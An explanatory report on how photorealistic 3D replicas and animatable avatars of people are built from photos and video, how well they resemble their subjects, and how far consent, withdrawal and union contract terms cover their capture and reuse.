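# Consent, provenance and misuse risks of photorealistic volumetric capture of people

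## What is volumetric capture of a person?

Volumetric capture means recording a person or place so that viewers can see it in 3D from positions where no camera stood. Software builds a 3D model from ordinary photographs or video taken from several sides, and a computer can then display the model on a flat screen or in a headset. Film and game studios use the technique to digitise performers, and companies such as Apple and Meta are developing it for calls in which the other person appears to be in the room. A realistic model of an identifiable real person is a 3D replica, whether or not that person agreed to it.

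Photogrammetry came first, followed by neural radiance fields in 2020 and 3D Gaussian splatting in 2023. The three methods differ in what the finished file contains and in how much of what a viewer sees can be traced to a photograph.

### From photographs to a model

Photogrammetry software finds the same small details, such as the corner of an eye or a shirt button, in many overlapping photographs. It uses the matches to work out where each camera was and which way it pointed, then triangulates the position of each detail from two or more cameras. The University of Illinois Chicago (UIC) describes a sequence in which this produces a sparse cloud of points, further algorithms make the cloud denser, and the software turns it into a mesh (a surface of small triangles) textured with the original photographs. Pashaei and Starek (2024), in *Structure-from-Motion Photogrammetry*, call the process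 fully automated, highly accurate and cheaper than all earlier methods.

A photogrammetric file stores a surface and pictures of that surface. Very little of it is guesswork, which is why *Exploring Authenticity in NeRF and Gaussian Splatting* (2025) puts the method at the trustworthy end of a scale. The paper, from Starling Lab, a Stanford group that works on authenticating digital records, notes that courts and insurers already rely on photogrammetry. But the method needs hundreds or thousands of images, and it has trouble with some surfaces. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) lists featureless areas, shiny areas and thin structures as hard cases, which on a person means smooth skin, eyes and hair. It also notes that the step that makes the point cloud denser sometimes produces geometry that was never there.

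*NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the surface with a neural radiance field, a function computed by a small neural network. The function takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density, which is roughly how strongly whatever is at that point blocks light. To fit the network to a scene, the software renders pixels from it, compares them with the same pixels in real photographs, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference, repeating this some 100,000 to 300,000 times. Density depends only on the point, but colour also depends on the viewing direction, so a highlight can slide across an eyeball as the viewer moves without changing the eyeball's shape.

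The resulting file holds only the network's weights, with no points, triangles or photographs. It takes up about 5 MB, less than the photographs used to make it. Fitting one scene took one to two days on a single graphics processor. Each pixel of a new picture needs 256 runs of the network, which is about 164 million runs for an 800 by 800 image. The network returns a colour and a density for every point in space, but the fitting never checks the values at points that no photograph shows.

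3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), the method of Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, still represents a scene as semi-transparent material but replaces the neural network with a long list of coloured blobs. Each blob is a 3D Gaussian, a bell curve in space that is densest at its centre and fades outwards, and the software can stretch it into a needle or flatten it into a disc. The software starts by placing a blob at each of the sparse points from photogrammetry. It then draws the scene from the position of a real photograph, measures the error, adjusts every blob a little and repeats. Every hundred rounds, it copies small blobs and splits large ones in two where the picture is still wrong, and deletes any that have become nearly transparent.

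The scenes Kerbl and colleagues tested each used one to five million blobs. Fitting took 27 to 42 minutes on average, depending on the set of scenes, compared with 48 hours for the best radiance field of the time, and the finished models ran at more than 130 frames a second. That speed is the main reason so much of the field now uses splatting.

Starling Lab places radiance fields and splats in the middle of its scale, between photogrammetry and AI video generators, because they need far fewer images than photogrammetry and "fill in the gaps" between them. Kerbl and colleagues saw artefacts wherever the photographs covered a region poorly, and completely wrong base colours where a whole range of angles was missing. For now such failures are easy to spot, since the back of a head that nobody photographed tends to be missing or smeared. Starling Lab worries that later tools will fill in the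 same gap convincingly.

### What one Gaussian holds, and how a pixel gets its colour

A standard splat file stores 59 numbers for each Gaussian. The breakdown below follows *Smaller and Faster 3DGS via Post-Training Dictionary Learning* (2026), and the split of the colour numbers comes from *3DGS.zip* (2024), a survey of compression methods.

| Property | Numbers | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 3 | Where the centre sits in space |
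| Scale | 3 | How far the blob extends along each of its own axes |
| Rotation | 4 | Which way those axes point |
| Opacity | 1 | How much the blob hides what lies behind it |
| Colour | 48 | 3 for the base colour, 45 for how it changes with viewing direction |

Scale and rotation together give the shape. With centre μ, a scaling matrix S and a rotation matrix R, the blob's density at a point x is

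$$G(x) = e^{-\frac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}, \qquad \Sigma = R S S^T R^T$$

The file stores S and R separately because if the software adjusted Σ directly, it would soon produce matrices that describe no possible shape.

To draw a picture, the renderer projects every blob onto the image as a soft ellipse (the "splat"), sorts the blobs by distance and blends them from front to back. The colour C of one pixel is

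$$C = L_1\alpha_1 c_1 + L_2\alpha_2 c_2 + \dots + L_N\alpha_N c_N, \qquad L_1 = 1, \quad L_{k+1} = L_k\,(1 - \alpha_k)$$

Here c is a blob's colour from this direction. Kerbl (2025) explains in *The Impact and Outlook of 3D Gaussian Splatting* that α is the blob's learned opacity multiplied by its splat's falloff at this pixel. L is the share of light that gets past everything in front of the blob, so it is 1 for the nearest one.

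Suppose three Gaussians overlap at a pixel, with α values of 0.6, 0.5 and 1.0 from front to back. The first contributes 0.6 of its colour and lets 0.4 through. The second takes half of that, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and leaves 0.2. The third is fully opaque and takes all of the rest, 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2. The weights add up to 1. If the red values of the three blobs are 200, 100 and 50, the pixel's red value is 120 + 20 + 10 = 150. (A radiance field blends its samples along the ray by the same rule; it just has to ask the network for each one.)

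From the opposite side, the same three blobs have the same α values, but the opaque one is now in front. Its weight is 1.0, so the other two contribute nothing to the pixel, though they are still in the file. Any single picture of a splat model shows a small part of what the file contains, which will matter a good deal for hidden marks.

At 4 bytes each, the 59 numbers in the table take 236 bytes per Gaussian, so a million Gaussians need about 236 MB before compression. At that rate, the average sizes of 411 to 734 MB that Kerbl and colleagues measured imply roughly 1.7 to 3.1 million Gaussians per scene. Colour accounts for 192 of the 236 bytes, and compression tools usually reduce it first. Removing all 45 direction-dependent numbers would shrink a model to 56 MB per million Gaussians, and *3DGS.zip* cites an experiment in which scenes trained without them still had competitive quality.

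The model fits on a memory stick, and anyone who copies the file gets it at full quality without needing the photographs or the capture equipment. The model is also easy to edit because it is a list of separate blobs, which a user can delete, recolour or move into another scene. Deng, Nakra and Wu (2026) observe in *Position*, a paper on watermarking splat models, that people increasingly package and share these models as goods in their own right, and that being easy to edit also makes them easier to use without authorisation.

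### From a still model to an avatar

A plain splat of a person is static. Most systems animate it with a parametric model, a generic face or body whose form depends on a short list of numbers. The usual choice for heads is FLAME, a mesh with 5,023 vertices and 9,976 triangles according to *GaussianSpeech* (2024). Changing the expression numbers opens the mesh's mouth or raises its brows.

Qian, Kirschstein and colleagues (2023), in *GaussianAvatars*, worked out how to hang a photorealistic head on that mesh. They film a person with several cameras at once and fit FLAME to every frame. They place one Gaussian at the centre of each triangle and record its position, rotation and size relative to that triangle, whatever the triangle is doing. When the mesh moves, the renderer converts back to real space:

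$$\mu' = kR\mu + T, \qquad r' = Rr, \qquad s' = ks$$

T is the triangle's centre, R its orientation and k its size. Saunders, in *Gaussian Head Avatars*, a plain-language guide from the same month, gives the example of a mouth opening. If a triangle on the chin drops by 1 cm and turns by 5 degrees, the Gaussians attached to it do the same. One Gaussian per triangle is far too few for hair or wrinkles, so the software adds more during fitting and attaches each new one to the same triangle as the Gaussian it came from. The number identifying that triangle is the sixtieth in each Gaussian's list.

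In the first attempts of Qian and colleagues, the head looked right in the recorded poses but showed spikes and blobs in new poses and expressions, because some Gaussians had drifted away from their triangles or grown much larger than them. When a large Gaussian is attached to a small triangle, tiny rotations of the triangle cause visible jitter. Adding penalties on distance and size during fitting fixed most of these problems.

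The result is an avatar, which any source of the right numbers can animate. A user can set them by hand or take them from a video of another person. The Qian and colleagues poster shows the second method, with one person's head performing the expressions and poses of another. *GaussianSpeech* takes the numbers from a sound recording. The whole-body counterpart of FLAME is SMPL, a model of body shape and posture that Loper, Mahmood and colleagues learned from data. *Habitat-GS* (2026), a navigation simulator built on splatting, describes the common method, which defines the Gaussians on a body in a neutral pose and then moves them to a new pose by skinning. In skinning, every point follows a weighted mix of the movements of nearby joints.

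Newer methods are removing the need to fit a model to each person separately. *Large-Scale High-Quality 3D Gaussian Head Reconstruction from Multi-View Captures* (Ntavelis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained at Apple on more than 10,000 people, recorded with a 16-camera rig. Given pictures of a new person, the network produces a head in a single pass. The head is made of Gaussians anchored to a neutral template, each described by 23 numbers, and software can animate it by mixing preset expressions. Other methods aim to work from much less input, such as *UIKA* (2026), which builds animatable heads from any number of casual photos.

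An avatar therefore contains more guesswork than a still model. The person may never have made the expression on screen or said the words. When a network predicts the head, it fills in whatever the photographs don't determine with what it learned from other people's faces.

### What 4D capture adds

4D capture is volumetric capture that also records movement over time. Fitting a new model to every frame, the simplest method, produces too much data to be practical. A million Gaussians at 30 frames a second take up 7 GB a second, or about 425 GB a minute.

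Kerbl describes three ways around this. One keeps a single set of Gaussians for the whole recording and lets each of them move and turn while its colour, opacity and size stay fixed, so a Gaussian on the left cheek stays on the left cheek. Another fits one set that deforms over time, which cut training to tens of minutes and allowed playback at tens of frames a second on ordinary graphics cards. The most recent sorts the scene by how fast it changes. It reuses the same Gaussians for a wall or a sofa across long stretches and gives hands and faces short-lived ones, and the memory needed at any moment stays roughly constant even when the recording lasts minutes.

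A 4D capture lets a viewer watch a person's own performance from anywhere in the room. A capture of a dancer, for example, plays the dance that took place. Qian and colleagues stress that such recordings replay well but cannot be animated, whereas their avatars can. Their method takes film of a person from several cameras, which is also what a 4D studio records, so footage shot for replay can later be used to build an avatar.

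### The file, the view and the person

The 3D file of a captured person is separate from both the person and the 2D pictures that a renderer draws from it. With still images, people can usually treat the picture and the file as one thing. Deng and colleagues call the 3D file the model domain and the rendered pictures the rendering domain, and they note that an attacker may have access to either one.

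The model file is a list of Gaussians, perhaps with a face or body mesh attached. A rendered view is an ordinary image or video that opens on any phone and contains none of the 59 numbers that describe each Gaussian. The person's face and body, and their interest in what others do with them, exist independently of any file. A signature on the model file does not authenticate a screen recording of it. Capture software builds a model from pictures of a subject from many sides, so someone with enough rendered views can build a second file of the same person without access to the first.

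The most important distinction is between a 3D replica and a deepfake video. A deepfake video shows a real person doing or saying something that never happened, and its angle, words and length are fixed. People who share it pass on only that clip, and its maker needs the software and source material to produce another. Anyone with a copy of a 3D replica can use it to make new material. With a still model, they can create any number of new views in any setting. With an avatar, they can also create new performances, driven by their own face in front of a webcam or by a sound file.

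## How much footage does it take to reconstruct someone?

One ordinary photograph is now enough to make an avatar of a person, and a laptop with a gaming graphics card can do this in about a second. In late 2023, the head avatars of Qian and colleagues still needed video recorded by several cameras at once. The newer systems need only one photograph because their developers first trained them on recordings of thousands or even millions of other people.

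To measure quality, researchers usually hold back some real frames of a person, render the model in the same pose from the same camera position, and compare the two pictures. The most common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB), where higher is better:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{e}$$

Here e is the typical (root-mean-square) error of a pixel on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. That error is about 8 steps at 30 dB, 16 at 24 dB and 26 at 20 dB. PSNR is a crude guide to likeness, because the score drops if the whole face sits slightly too far to the left, even when every feature is right.

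### From 200 cameras to one phone

Meta's Codec Avatars Lab uses an expensive capture setup. *Large-scale Codec Avatars* (Li, Khirodkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a rig of 200 synchronised cameras that film in 4K while a participant moves about. The cameras capture nearly all of the person's skin and clothing, and because they all record the same instant, the software doesn't have to work out how the person moved between pictures. Reconstruction can also take a lot of computing. *OMG-Avatar* (Ren, Liu and Hoi, 2026) mentions a 2024 head system that needs a multi-camera rig and then more than 20 hours of training.

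A phone can replace the rig if the person turns on the spot while the camera stays still. But people sway as they turn, and photogrammetry assumes a still subject. *GSAC* (Zhang, Watkins and Sarkar, 2025) handles this with a body model. For each frame, the software estimates the pose of the body, hands and face and fits SMPL-X, a version of the SMPL body mesh with fingers and facial expressions. It then attaches Gaussians to the mesh, much as Qian and colleagues do for heads, and corrects them against the real frames. Because the Gaussians move with the body, a frame of someone's left side and a frame of their back both improve the same model, as pictures from two cameras would.

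One volunteer recorded 20 seconds of video on an iPhone 12 Pro. Fitting the body mesh to 80 to 120 frames takes 20 to 35 minutes on an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card, and training takes about another 12 minutes. Zhang and colleagues put the total at about 40 minutes. An earlier system they build on used body fits that took about 13 hours on two graphics cards.

The phone pipeline scored between 26.8 and 30.0 dB on four people from a public research dataset. Like the phone clip, those recordings show a person turning in front of a fixed camera, but Zhang and colleagues describe such datasets as cleaner than everyday video, and they show the phone clip's result only in pictures. Underarms come out badly because the volunteers kept their arms down, and hair comes out badly when the software separates the person from the background poorly. Each new outfit requires a new video and another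 round of training.

A clip like this needs a subject who cooperates, or who at least turns right round in front of the camera. A photograph doesn't.

### How one photograph becomes an avatar

A photo of a face contains nothing about the back of the head, so no amount of fitting to that photo can recover it. One-photo methods have a trained network predict it instead. OMG-Avatar, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, builds a head and shoulders in 0.2 seconds, as follows:

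1. Software fits the FLAME head mesh to the face in the photo, which gives the head's shape, pose and expression.
2. A general-purpose image network converts the photo into features, which are lists of numbers describing what is at each spot, and also produces a description of the picture as a whole.
3. The software splits the mesh more and more finely, until it has about 80,000 points. For each point it finds the matching spot in the photo, reads off the features there, and checks whether the point is visible or another part of the head hides it.
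4. A separate pathway ignores the matching spot. From the description of the whole picture and the point's place on the head, it predicts what ought to be there, such as hair of a certain colour at the nape.
5. The software adds the two results and turns each point into one Gaussian. A further 9,000 or so Gaussians make up the shoulders.

The sum in the last step is

$$F = F_{\text{global}} + M \cdot F_{\text{local}}$$

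where F_local is what the software read off the photo, F_global is the prediction, and M is 1 for a visible point and 0 for a hidden one. At the nape M is 0, so the Gaussian there depends entirely on the prediction.

Ren and colleagues trained the network on 15,204 interview clips. They repeatedly gave it one frame and scored how closely it reproduced another from the same clip. From about 766,000 frames, it learned how faces change when people turn, talk or smile. Interviews rarely show anyone from behind, and the avatars have noticeable artefacts when viewed from more than about 60 degrees off the front.

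Meta's *FiCA* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a head from one photo in about five seconds. It first unwraps the visible surface of the head into a flat map, with gaps where the photo doesn't show it. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then produces a complete map of colour and shape. A second network corrects this map against the photo, and a third turns it into Gaussians that can be animated with anyone's expressions. The training set contained studio captures of 1,932 people and iPhone captures of 12,439.

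When a subject supplies less footage, the system relies more on what it has learned from footage of other people. Li and colleagues measured which kind of footage helps most by training three versions of their full-body model: one only on studio recordings, one only on ordinary video, and one on a million ordinary videos followed by studio recordings of 2,737 people. The studio-only version scored 29.7 dB on new people in the studio and 26.6 dB on people in ordinary video, while the combined version scored 30.5 and 28.2. Raising the number of ordinary videos from 10,000 to a million barely changed the studio score but added 0.5 dB on ordinary footage. So a large stock of strangers' videos helps most when the system works from a casual snapshot, and studio recordings sharpen the result.

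### What the network makes up

*RAGA* (Mubashshira, Quarles and Desai, November 2026) describes a system that makes a full-body avatar from one photo. Across 163 test clips, the photo covered on average 40% of the flattened map of the body's surface, and the network predicted the other 60%.

RAGA can also replace predictions with observations when more pictures of the person become available, without retraining. Adding later video frames raised the coverage to 78%. In one example, the large floral pattern on the back of a dress became more accurate, and in another, a belt appeared that the first version had missed. But on frames turned at least 135 degrees away from the photo, PSNR rose only from 23.0 to 23.7 dB. A plain back in roughly the right colour evidently scores almost as well as the real one, so a good PSNR is weak evidence that the unseen side is accurate.

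Reconstruction methods also often invent the inside of the mouth. Kim and colleagues present it as a strength that their diffusion model can generate a mouth interior and pupils that the portrait doesn't show. In OMG-Avatar, a final network refines each rendered image, sharpening teeth and adding the forehead wrinkles that come with raised eyebrows. Part of the person's appearance therefore comes from a network that every avatar shares, rather than from the photo or the Gaussians.

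*GauBlend* (Zhao, Hung and colleagues), another system from November 2026, goes further with wrinkles. Its diffusion model generates 15 adjustments to the face's appearance along with the avatar, and the software blends them according to the expression. The avatar can therefore gain forehead creases that aren't in the photo or lose ones that are. The photo isn't enough to tell whether the real person's forehead creases that way.

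Zhao and colleagues also had too little real footage of the backs of heads at first, so they trained on side and rear views generated by another model, then added real multi-camera video. The generated views still cause visible errors. The system gets the shape of hats wrong, because the real multi-camera videos rarely include hats. It also can't move the tongue, and it struggles to turn a nearly neutral face into a deep frown.

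These systems represent the body under clothing with only a generic mesh. RAGA estimates the body's proportions from the positions of the joints and the outline of the figure, and the Gaussians on top reproduce the look of the clothes. The method does not check the hidden shape against the person's real body. Loose clothes cause visible errors, and in the first version of Li and colleagues' model a skirt moved like a pair of trousers. They corrected this with extra training on 147 people in loose garments.

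*InstantHand* (2026) describes a method for reconstructing a hand from one photo. The method keeps what the photo shows and fills in the missing parts from what its network learned from other hands.

### How close the likeness gets

The scores for the five one-photo systems below come from each system's own tests. Only RAGA's playback speed includes the time needed to track the movements that drive the avatar.

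| System | Covers | Time to build | Playback (frames per second) | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Head and shoulders | 0.2 s | 126 on an RTX 4090 | 22.7 dB |
| Kim and colleagues | Head | About 5 s | "Real-time" | 24.5 dB, face area only |
| Zhao and colleagues | Head | One pass, no time given | 114 on an RTX 3090 | 20.4 dB |
| Li and colleagues | Full body | Seconds | 586 on a data-centre A100 | 27.7 dB on ordinary video |
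| Mubashshira and colleagues | Full body | 1.08 s on a laptop | 21 on the same laptop | 23.8 dB |

Speed figures that leave out tracking can omit most of the processing time. GUAVA, an upper-body system, animates in real time when it is given the poses. When Mubashshira and colleagues ran it with its own tracker on their laptop, each frame took 7.28 seconds, nearly all of it spent on tracking.

Supplying poses also inflates the quality scores. RAGA scored 23.8 dB when it was given the body pose and camera position for every frame. When it had to estimate them from the pictures, as it would with a stranger's photo, the score fell to 19.9 dB. The other systems in the comparison were not tested this way.

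Video still gives a better likeness than a single photo when the person is unlike those in the training data. RAGA's tests compare the two on the same people under the same protocol. On three datasets not used to train RAGA, its one-photo avatars scored 25.9 dB, while GART, a 2024 method that trains on a video of each person, scored 28.5 dB. Over all 163 clips the gap shrank to 0.25 dB, but most of those clips come from a fashion dataset that also supplied some of RAGA's training videos.

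To measure likeness in the everyday sense, the papers use a face-recognition network, which converts each face into a long list of numbers. The identity score is the cosine similarity between the source photo's list and the rendered avatar's list. A score of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The method of Ren and colleagues has two pathways, one that reads the photo and one that predicts. Removing either one lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.43.

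Identity scores from different papers aren't comparable. GAGAvatar, a 2024 head system that all three head papers tested, scores 0.82 in Ren and colleagues' paper, 0.93 in Zhao and colleagues' and 0.35 in Kim and colleagues'. The three papers used different recognition software, and Kim and colleagues tested on their own studio recordings. Neither Ren and colleagues' paper nor Zhao and colleagues' reports what two genuine photographs of the same person would score, so it's unclear how far 0.87 falls below that.

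The highest scores also come from the easiest test, in which a person's own later movements drive the avatar. Someone impersonating a stranger would drive it with their own face. In the test of this case, called cross-identity reenactment, OMG-Avatar's identity score drops from 0.87 to 0.66 and GauBlend's from 0.94 to 0.74. Zhao and colleagues asked 22 people to judge such videos, and the participants preferred GauBlend to four rival systems in 80% to 94% of comparisons. They chose between synthetic videos, so the study doesn't show whether they would have mistaken any of them for a real recording.

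### Who can use these systems today

Outside researchers have run at least nine systems that reconstruct a person's head or body from one photo. Zhao and colleagues tested five open-source head systems using their released files, and Mubashshira and colleagues did the same with four body systems. Hardware requirements vary. On the laptop used in the RAGA tests, the body model LHM ran out of memory, while its successor LHM++ built an avatar in 4 seconds and another body model, IDOL, took 9 seconds.

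People outside avatar research already use these models as ready-made parts. *GN0* (2026), a project on navigation by robots and other agents, adds moving humans to its simulated scenes. It runs single photos through LHM, attaches the results to body meshes, and animates them with stock movements from Mixamo, an online library of character animations.

Zhang and colleagues publish their whole pipeline for phone video, along with a packaged software environment and an editor for the Unity game engine. In the editor, a user can pose the avatar or apply a ready-made dance. Someone with a strong gaming PC who is comfortable installing research software could do this alone. An untrained person could record the clip but would probably get stuck after that. That obstacle goes away once somebody builds a web page that runs a released model on photos visitors upload.

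The newest work is less accessible. Mubashshira and colleagues promise to release their code, and the main texts of the two Meta papers don't mention a release. Finished consumer products require the least from their users. Apple's Personas, which represent headset wearers in video calls, had already attracted attention in December 2023, when Saunders judged the research prototypes of the time to be far better than Personas.

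### What developers say about misuse

In the same article, Saunders complained that only two of the papers under review mentioned ethics, both briefly. Saunders thought the technology was still hard to misuse because the models were difficult to implement and needed a lot of data, but warned that the field was "only a handful of papers away from models that could do real harm". Both obstacles have since shrunk, because one photo is now enough data and released models save most of the implementation work.

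Ethics sections have still not become standard. GauBlend has none, even in its supplement. RAGA's main text ends with a statement on the use of language models to prepare the paper but doesn't discuss misuse. Zhang and colleagues report that their volunteers gave written consent to the use of their images, but they don't discuss what others might do with the tool. Neither Meta paper discusses misuse in its main text. Kim and colleagues suggest, as a promising use, altering a portrait with an image editor and turning the result into a drivable avatar, but they don't consider that the portrait might show someone other than the user.

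Ren and colleagues are the exception, naming deceptive and non-consensual deepfakes as a risk and promising two safeguards. The released code will put a visible mark on every image and video it generates, and they plan to add an invisible watermark later. The licence will forbid avatars of real individuals without their explicit consent, "particularly for commercial purposes". The team says the watermarks would make it possible to trace violations.

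All of these promises are in the future tense. Eight months later, Zhao and colleagues cited OMG-Avatar but left it out of their comparison with open-source systems, which suggests that no usable release existed, though they may have had other reasons. Even if the promises are kept, the marks go on the rendered images and videos, and the plan doesn't mention marking the avatar's Gaussians. Anyone who has the source code can delete the step that adds the marks, and a licence won't stop people who are willing to break it.

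## What does consent to being captured cover?

Consent to a capture covers the uses named in the consent form or contract, which are usually fewer than the finished model makes possible. A person can agree to one use of a capture and object to another. Whoever holds the recording from a half-hour session in a ring of cameras can keep finding uses for it for years.

### Five separate permissions

Five acts need permission, and each creates something that didn't exist before:

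1. Recording someone produces photographs or video of things the person actually did.
2. Building a 3D model produces views that nobody filmed, some of them partly invented.
3. Animating the model makes the person appear to move or speak in ways they never did.
4. Reusing or selling the recording or the model gives those abilities to people the subject has never met.
5. Training other models on it carries what the software learned from one person's face or body into avatars of everybody else.

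A dancer who agrees to a 4D capture for an exhibition expects visitors to watch that dance, and hasn't agreed to an avatar that performs in an advertisement. Even if an actor declines a scan, a studio can still model them from ordinary footage.

Ntavelis and colleagues at Apple distinguished consent to data use from consent to publication. Everyone they recorded gave written consent to the use of their data, and the paper's pictures show only the faces of people who also gave explicit written consent to publication.

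### What research volunteers signed

Avatar researchers train and test on the same few public collections of scanned volunteers, so the forms those volunteers signed matter well beyond the original studies. Kirschstein, Qian and colleagues (2023) recorded 222 people in Munich for *NeRSemble*, using 16 cameras for about three minutes per person, while the participants pulled faces, shook their hair and read sentences aloud. Every participant signed an agreement form that complies with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and can ask for deletion at any time. The paper's privacy paragraph doesn't list the uses on the form, but elsewhere the paper suggests several uses for the data, including video conferencing, the study of microexpressions and "re-enacting".

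The recordings keep gaining new uses. According to the Technical University of Munich's *The NeRSemble 3D Head Avatar Benchmark* (2025), researchers now compete to animate avatars built from them, and a 2026 version adds a contest to recover the 3D shape of a face from one image. Applicants fill in a form, accept terms of use and typically get access within a day. Whether a volunteer from 2023 agreed to all this depends on how broadly the consent form describes research.

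*ILSH* (2023), a set of head scans from Imperial College London, has a more itemised consent form, with separate boxes for storing head images, for using them to develop algorithms and train models, and for anonymising personal data. Anonymising offers little protection here, because anyone who knows the person can still recognise a photorealistic head without a name. The team also requires users to sign a licence and identify themselves, so that it can track who has the data.

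Meta's consent forms grant the most. *Codec Avatar Studio*, by Martinez, Kim and colleagues, describes a public release of 256 scanned heads and four scanned bodies. The participants, all adults, consented in writing to the capture and its distribution. The forms stated that the data were for research, that Meta would own them and might pass them to third parties, and that participants could withdraw at any time and still be paid. Pay was $50 an hour and came to about $14,000 in total, a little over $50 per person. The four people whose bodies were scanned were each filmed in minimal clothing for about 57 minutes. The release includes trained full-body avatars, and the paper shows one of a minimally clothed participant.

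Meta published all of it under an irrevocable Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the material for non-commercial purposes. The licence covers only rights that Meta holds, mainly copyright, and expressly does not license anyone's privacy or publicity rights. A downloader who animates a volunteer may therefore comply with the licence and still wrong that person. Ntavelis and colleagues also used the 256 heads, training on 244 and testing on the other 12. The forms described research by third parties, but the licence doesn't require Apple or anyone else to tell the volunteers about it.

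Other collections limit who can use them or for what purposes. *The Liverpool-York Head Model & The Headspace Dataset User Agreement Form*, from the University of York, gives access only to academic staff for non-commercial work and forbids resale. The *Terms of use* for facial recordings from Filmakademie, a German film school, prohibit racist, sexual and illegal uses. These terms bind the person who signs them but do little to restrict anyone who gets a copy from that person.

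Li and colleagues used a million ordinary videos for training. In describing these videos, they give the minimum resolution and note that each shows a single person, but they don't mention consent.

### Why withdrawal stops at the master copy

The GDPR gives people the right to withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. Utrecht University's *Data Subjects' Rights*, a guide for researchers, lists withdrawal and deletion among study participants' rights. The Munich team promises to enforce deletion when it distributes its data.

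In practice, "enforce" can mean roughly what CLEAR Global's *Legal issues* sets out for voice recordings. The organisation removes the person's contribution from its own systems, leaves it out of later releases, and contacts the downloaders it knows about. Imperial's list of identified users would help with the last step, but an open download leaves no record of whom to contact. York's agreement doesn't require users to delete the scan of someone who withdraws. Its shared folder also holds versions of the scans reprocessed for two other projects, so one request would have to reach several archives. CONP, the Canadian Open Neuroscience Platform, instead has participants told beforehand that they cannot withdraw data already shared. CONP's data are brain data, but the same difficulty applies to any copied file.

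Deleting a person's data from a trained model is harder still. *Learning Neural Parametric Head Models* (2022) fits a general model of head shape and expression to scans of many volunteers, and also promises deletion through the distribution process. Removing one person's scans from the download does not change the trained model. Those scans slightly changed a very large number of weights, and no single weight stores that person's face, so the only sure way to remove their influence is to retrain without them. No company will retrain a network built from a million videos for one request unless a regulator forces it to.

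Regulators have occasionally required companies to delete models trained on personal data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete users' photographs and the face-recognition models it had developed with them. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said in a 2024 opinion that whether a trained model is anonymous should be decided case by case. A volunteer who withdraws consent can therefore argue that the withdrawal should also apply to the model's weights, but has no routine way yet to enforce this.

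### Who holds the scan behind a consumer avatar

Consumer avatars involve a different arrangement because the person scanned is also the customer. Apple builds a Persona on the headset from images and 3D measurements that its cameras take of the wearer. Apple says these data are encrypted and stay on the device. A guest who borrows the headset can't use the owner's Persona. This restriction controls who can use the avatar through Apple's own software, but not what other people in a call do with what they see.

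Wilson, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-preserving Photorealistic Self-avatars in Mixed Reality*, identify where a likeness can leak. Another user can take a screenshot and look the person up. An app, a server or another user's compromised device can store the encoded identity features, the numbers from which the software draws the face, and use them to generate the person again later. Stealing the features is worse because the thief can animate the result, while someone with only pictures must first build a model, although that now takes seconds.

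Codec Avatars, Meta's lifelike avatars, raise the same problem with a larger company as the intermediary. According to UploadVR, a virtual-reality news site, a user can generate one from a selfie video, because Meta now needs its camera arrays only to train a universal model. UploadVR's *Meta 'Project Warhol' Pays Participants $50/Hour To Train Codec Avatars* reports that Meta pays people to supply that training data in sessions of facial expressions, sentences and hand gestures, and that the recruitment notice stated the purpose. Meta (2025) also released over 4,000 hours of two-person interactions, from more than 4,000 people, which it had used to train models that generate gestures and expressions for avatars.

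The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, examined the project when Meta was still called Facebook. The company planned to protect avatars by authenticating the user and the device and by encrypting data in hardware. EFF proposed checking only that the person driving an avatar is the person who made it, without revealing who that is. It also worried that the company itself might misuse avatars, for example in advertisements where avatars of a user's friends praise a product. It pointed out that the GDPR bars companies from collecting data for one purpose and using them for an unrelated one.

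Researchers are already proposing second uses for captured data. In *Who Is There With Me?*, Zhang, Nam and Kim suggest that the gaze and gesture patterns a headset uses to confirm a login could also animate the user's avatar while the user is away. They have not built the system, and they recommend doing the matching on the user's device because the dual use amplifies the privacy risk. Someone who agreed to a login check would need to be asked again before the same data was used to animate their avatar.

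### Film extras and the union terms

In July 2023, as US screen actors went on strike, the chief negotiator of their union, SAG-AFTRA, said that studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use the scans forever. The studios' association denied it. The contract that ended the strike gave the union's members a new right to informed consent and payment when a producer creates or uses a "digital replica" of them, the contract's term for a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or likeness.

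Performers have the right to refuse to be scanned, but SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) tells members that a producer may then decline to hire them. The union explains that producers made scanning a condition of work before, but performers now find out in advance. European law is stricter. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and EU regulators doubt that it usually is when an employer asks for it.

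SAG-AFTRA members ratified a new four-year deal in June 2026 with 91.42% of votes in favor (SAG-AFTRA, *Summer 2026*, 2026), though only about 19% of eligible members voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026). The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the terms on replicas, several of which close gaps between permissions.

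The most important provision of the new contract concerns replicas made without a scan. Producers can now build a replica from footage shot for the film, and the contract confirms that it carries the same protections as one made from a scan, so extras who were never scanned are also covered. When producers ask to scan someone, they must have a business reason they can state, though they don't have to volunteer it.

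Under the 2023 contract, a producer could use a replica to alter a performance without fresh consent, provided the change stayed within how the work was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The 2026 terms define "scripted" as a script the performer received by the last day they performed the scene, so a producer can't rewrite the scene afterwards and call the rewrite the script. Dubbing a performance into another language with a replica will need consent on films and shows that start shooting from July 2027. And when a producer sells a replica, the producer stays responsible for the performer's protections unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same duties in writing. (The NO FAKES bill, a proposed federal law, would also cap how long a licence over a living person's replica can last.)

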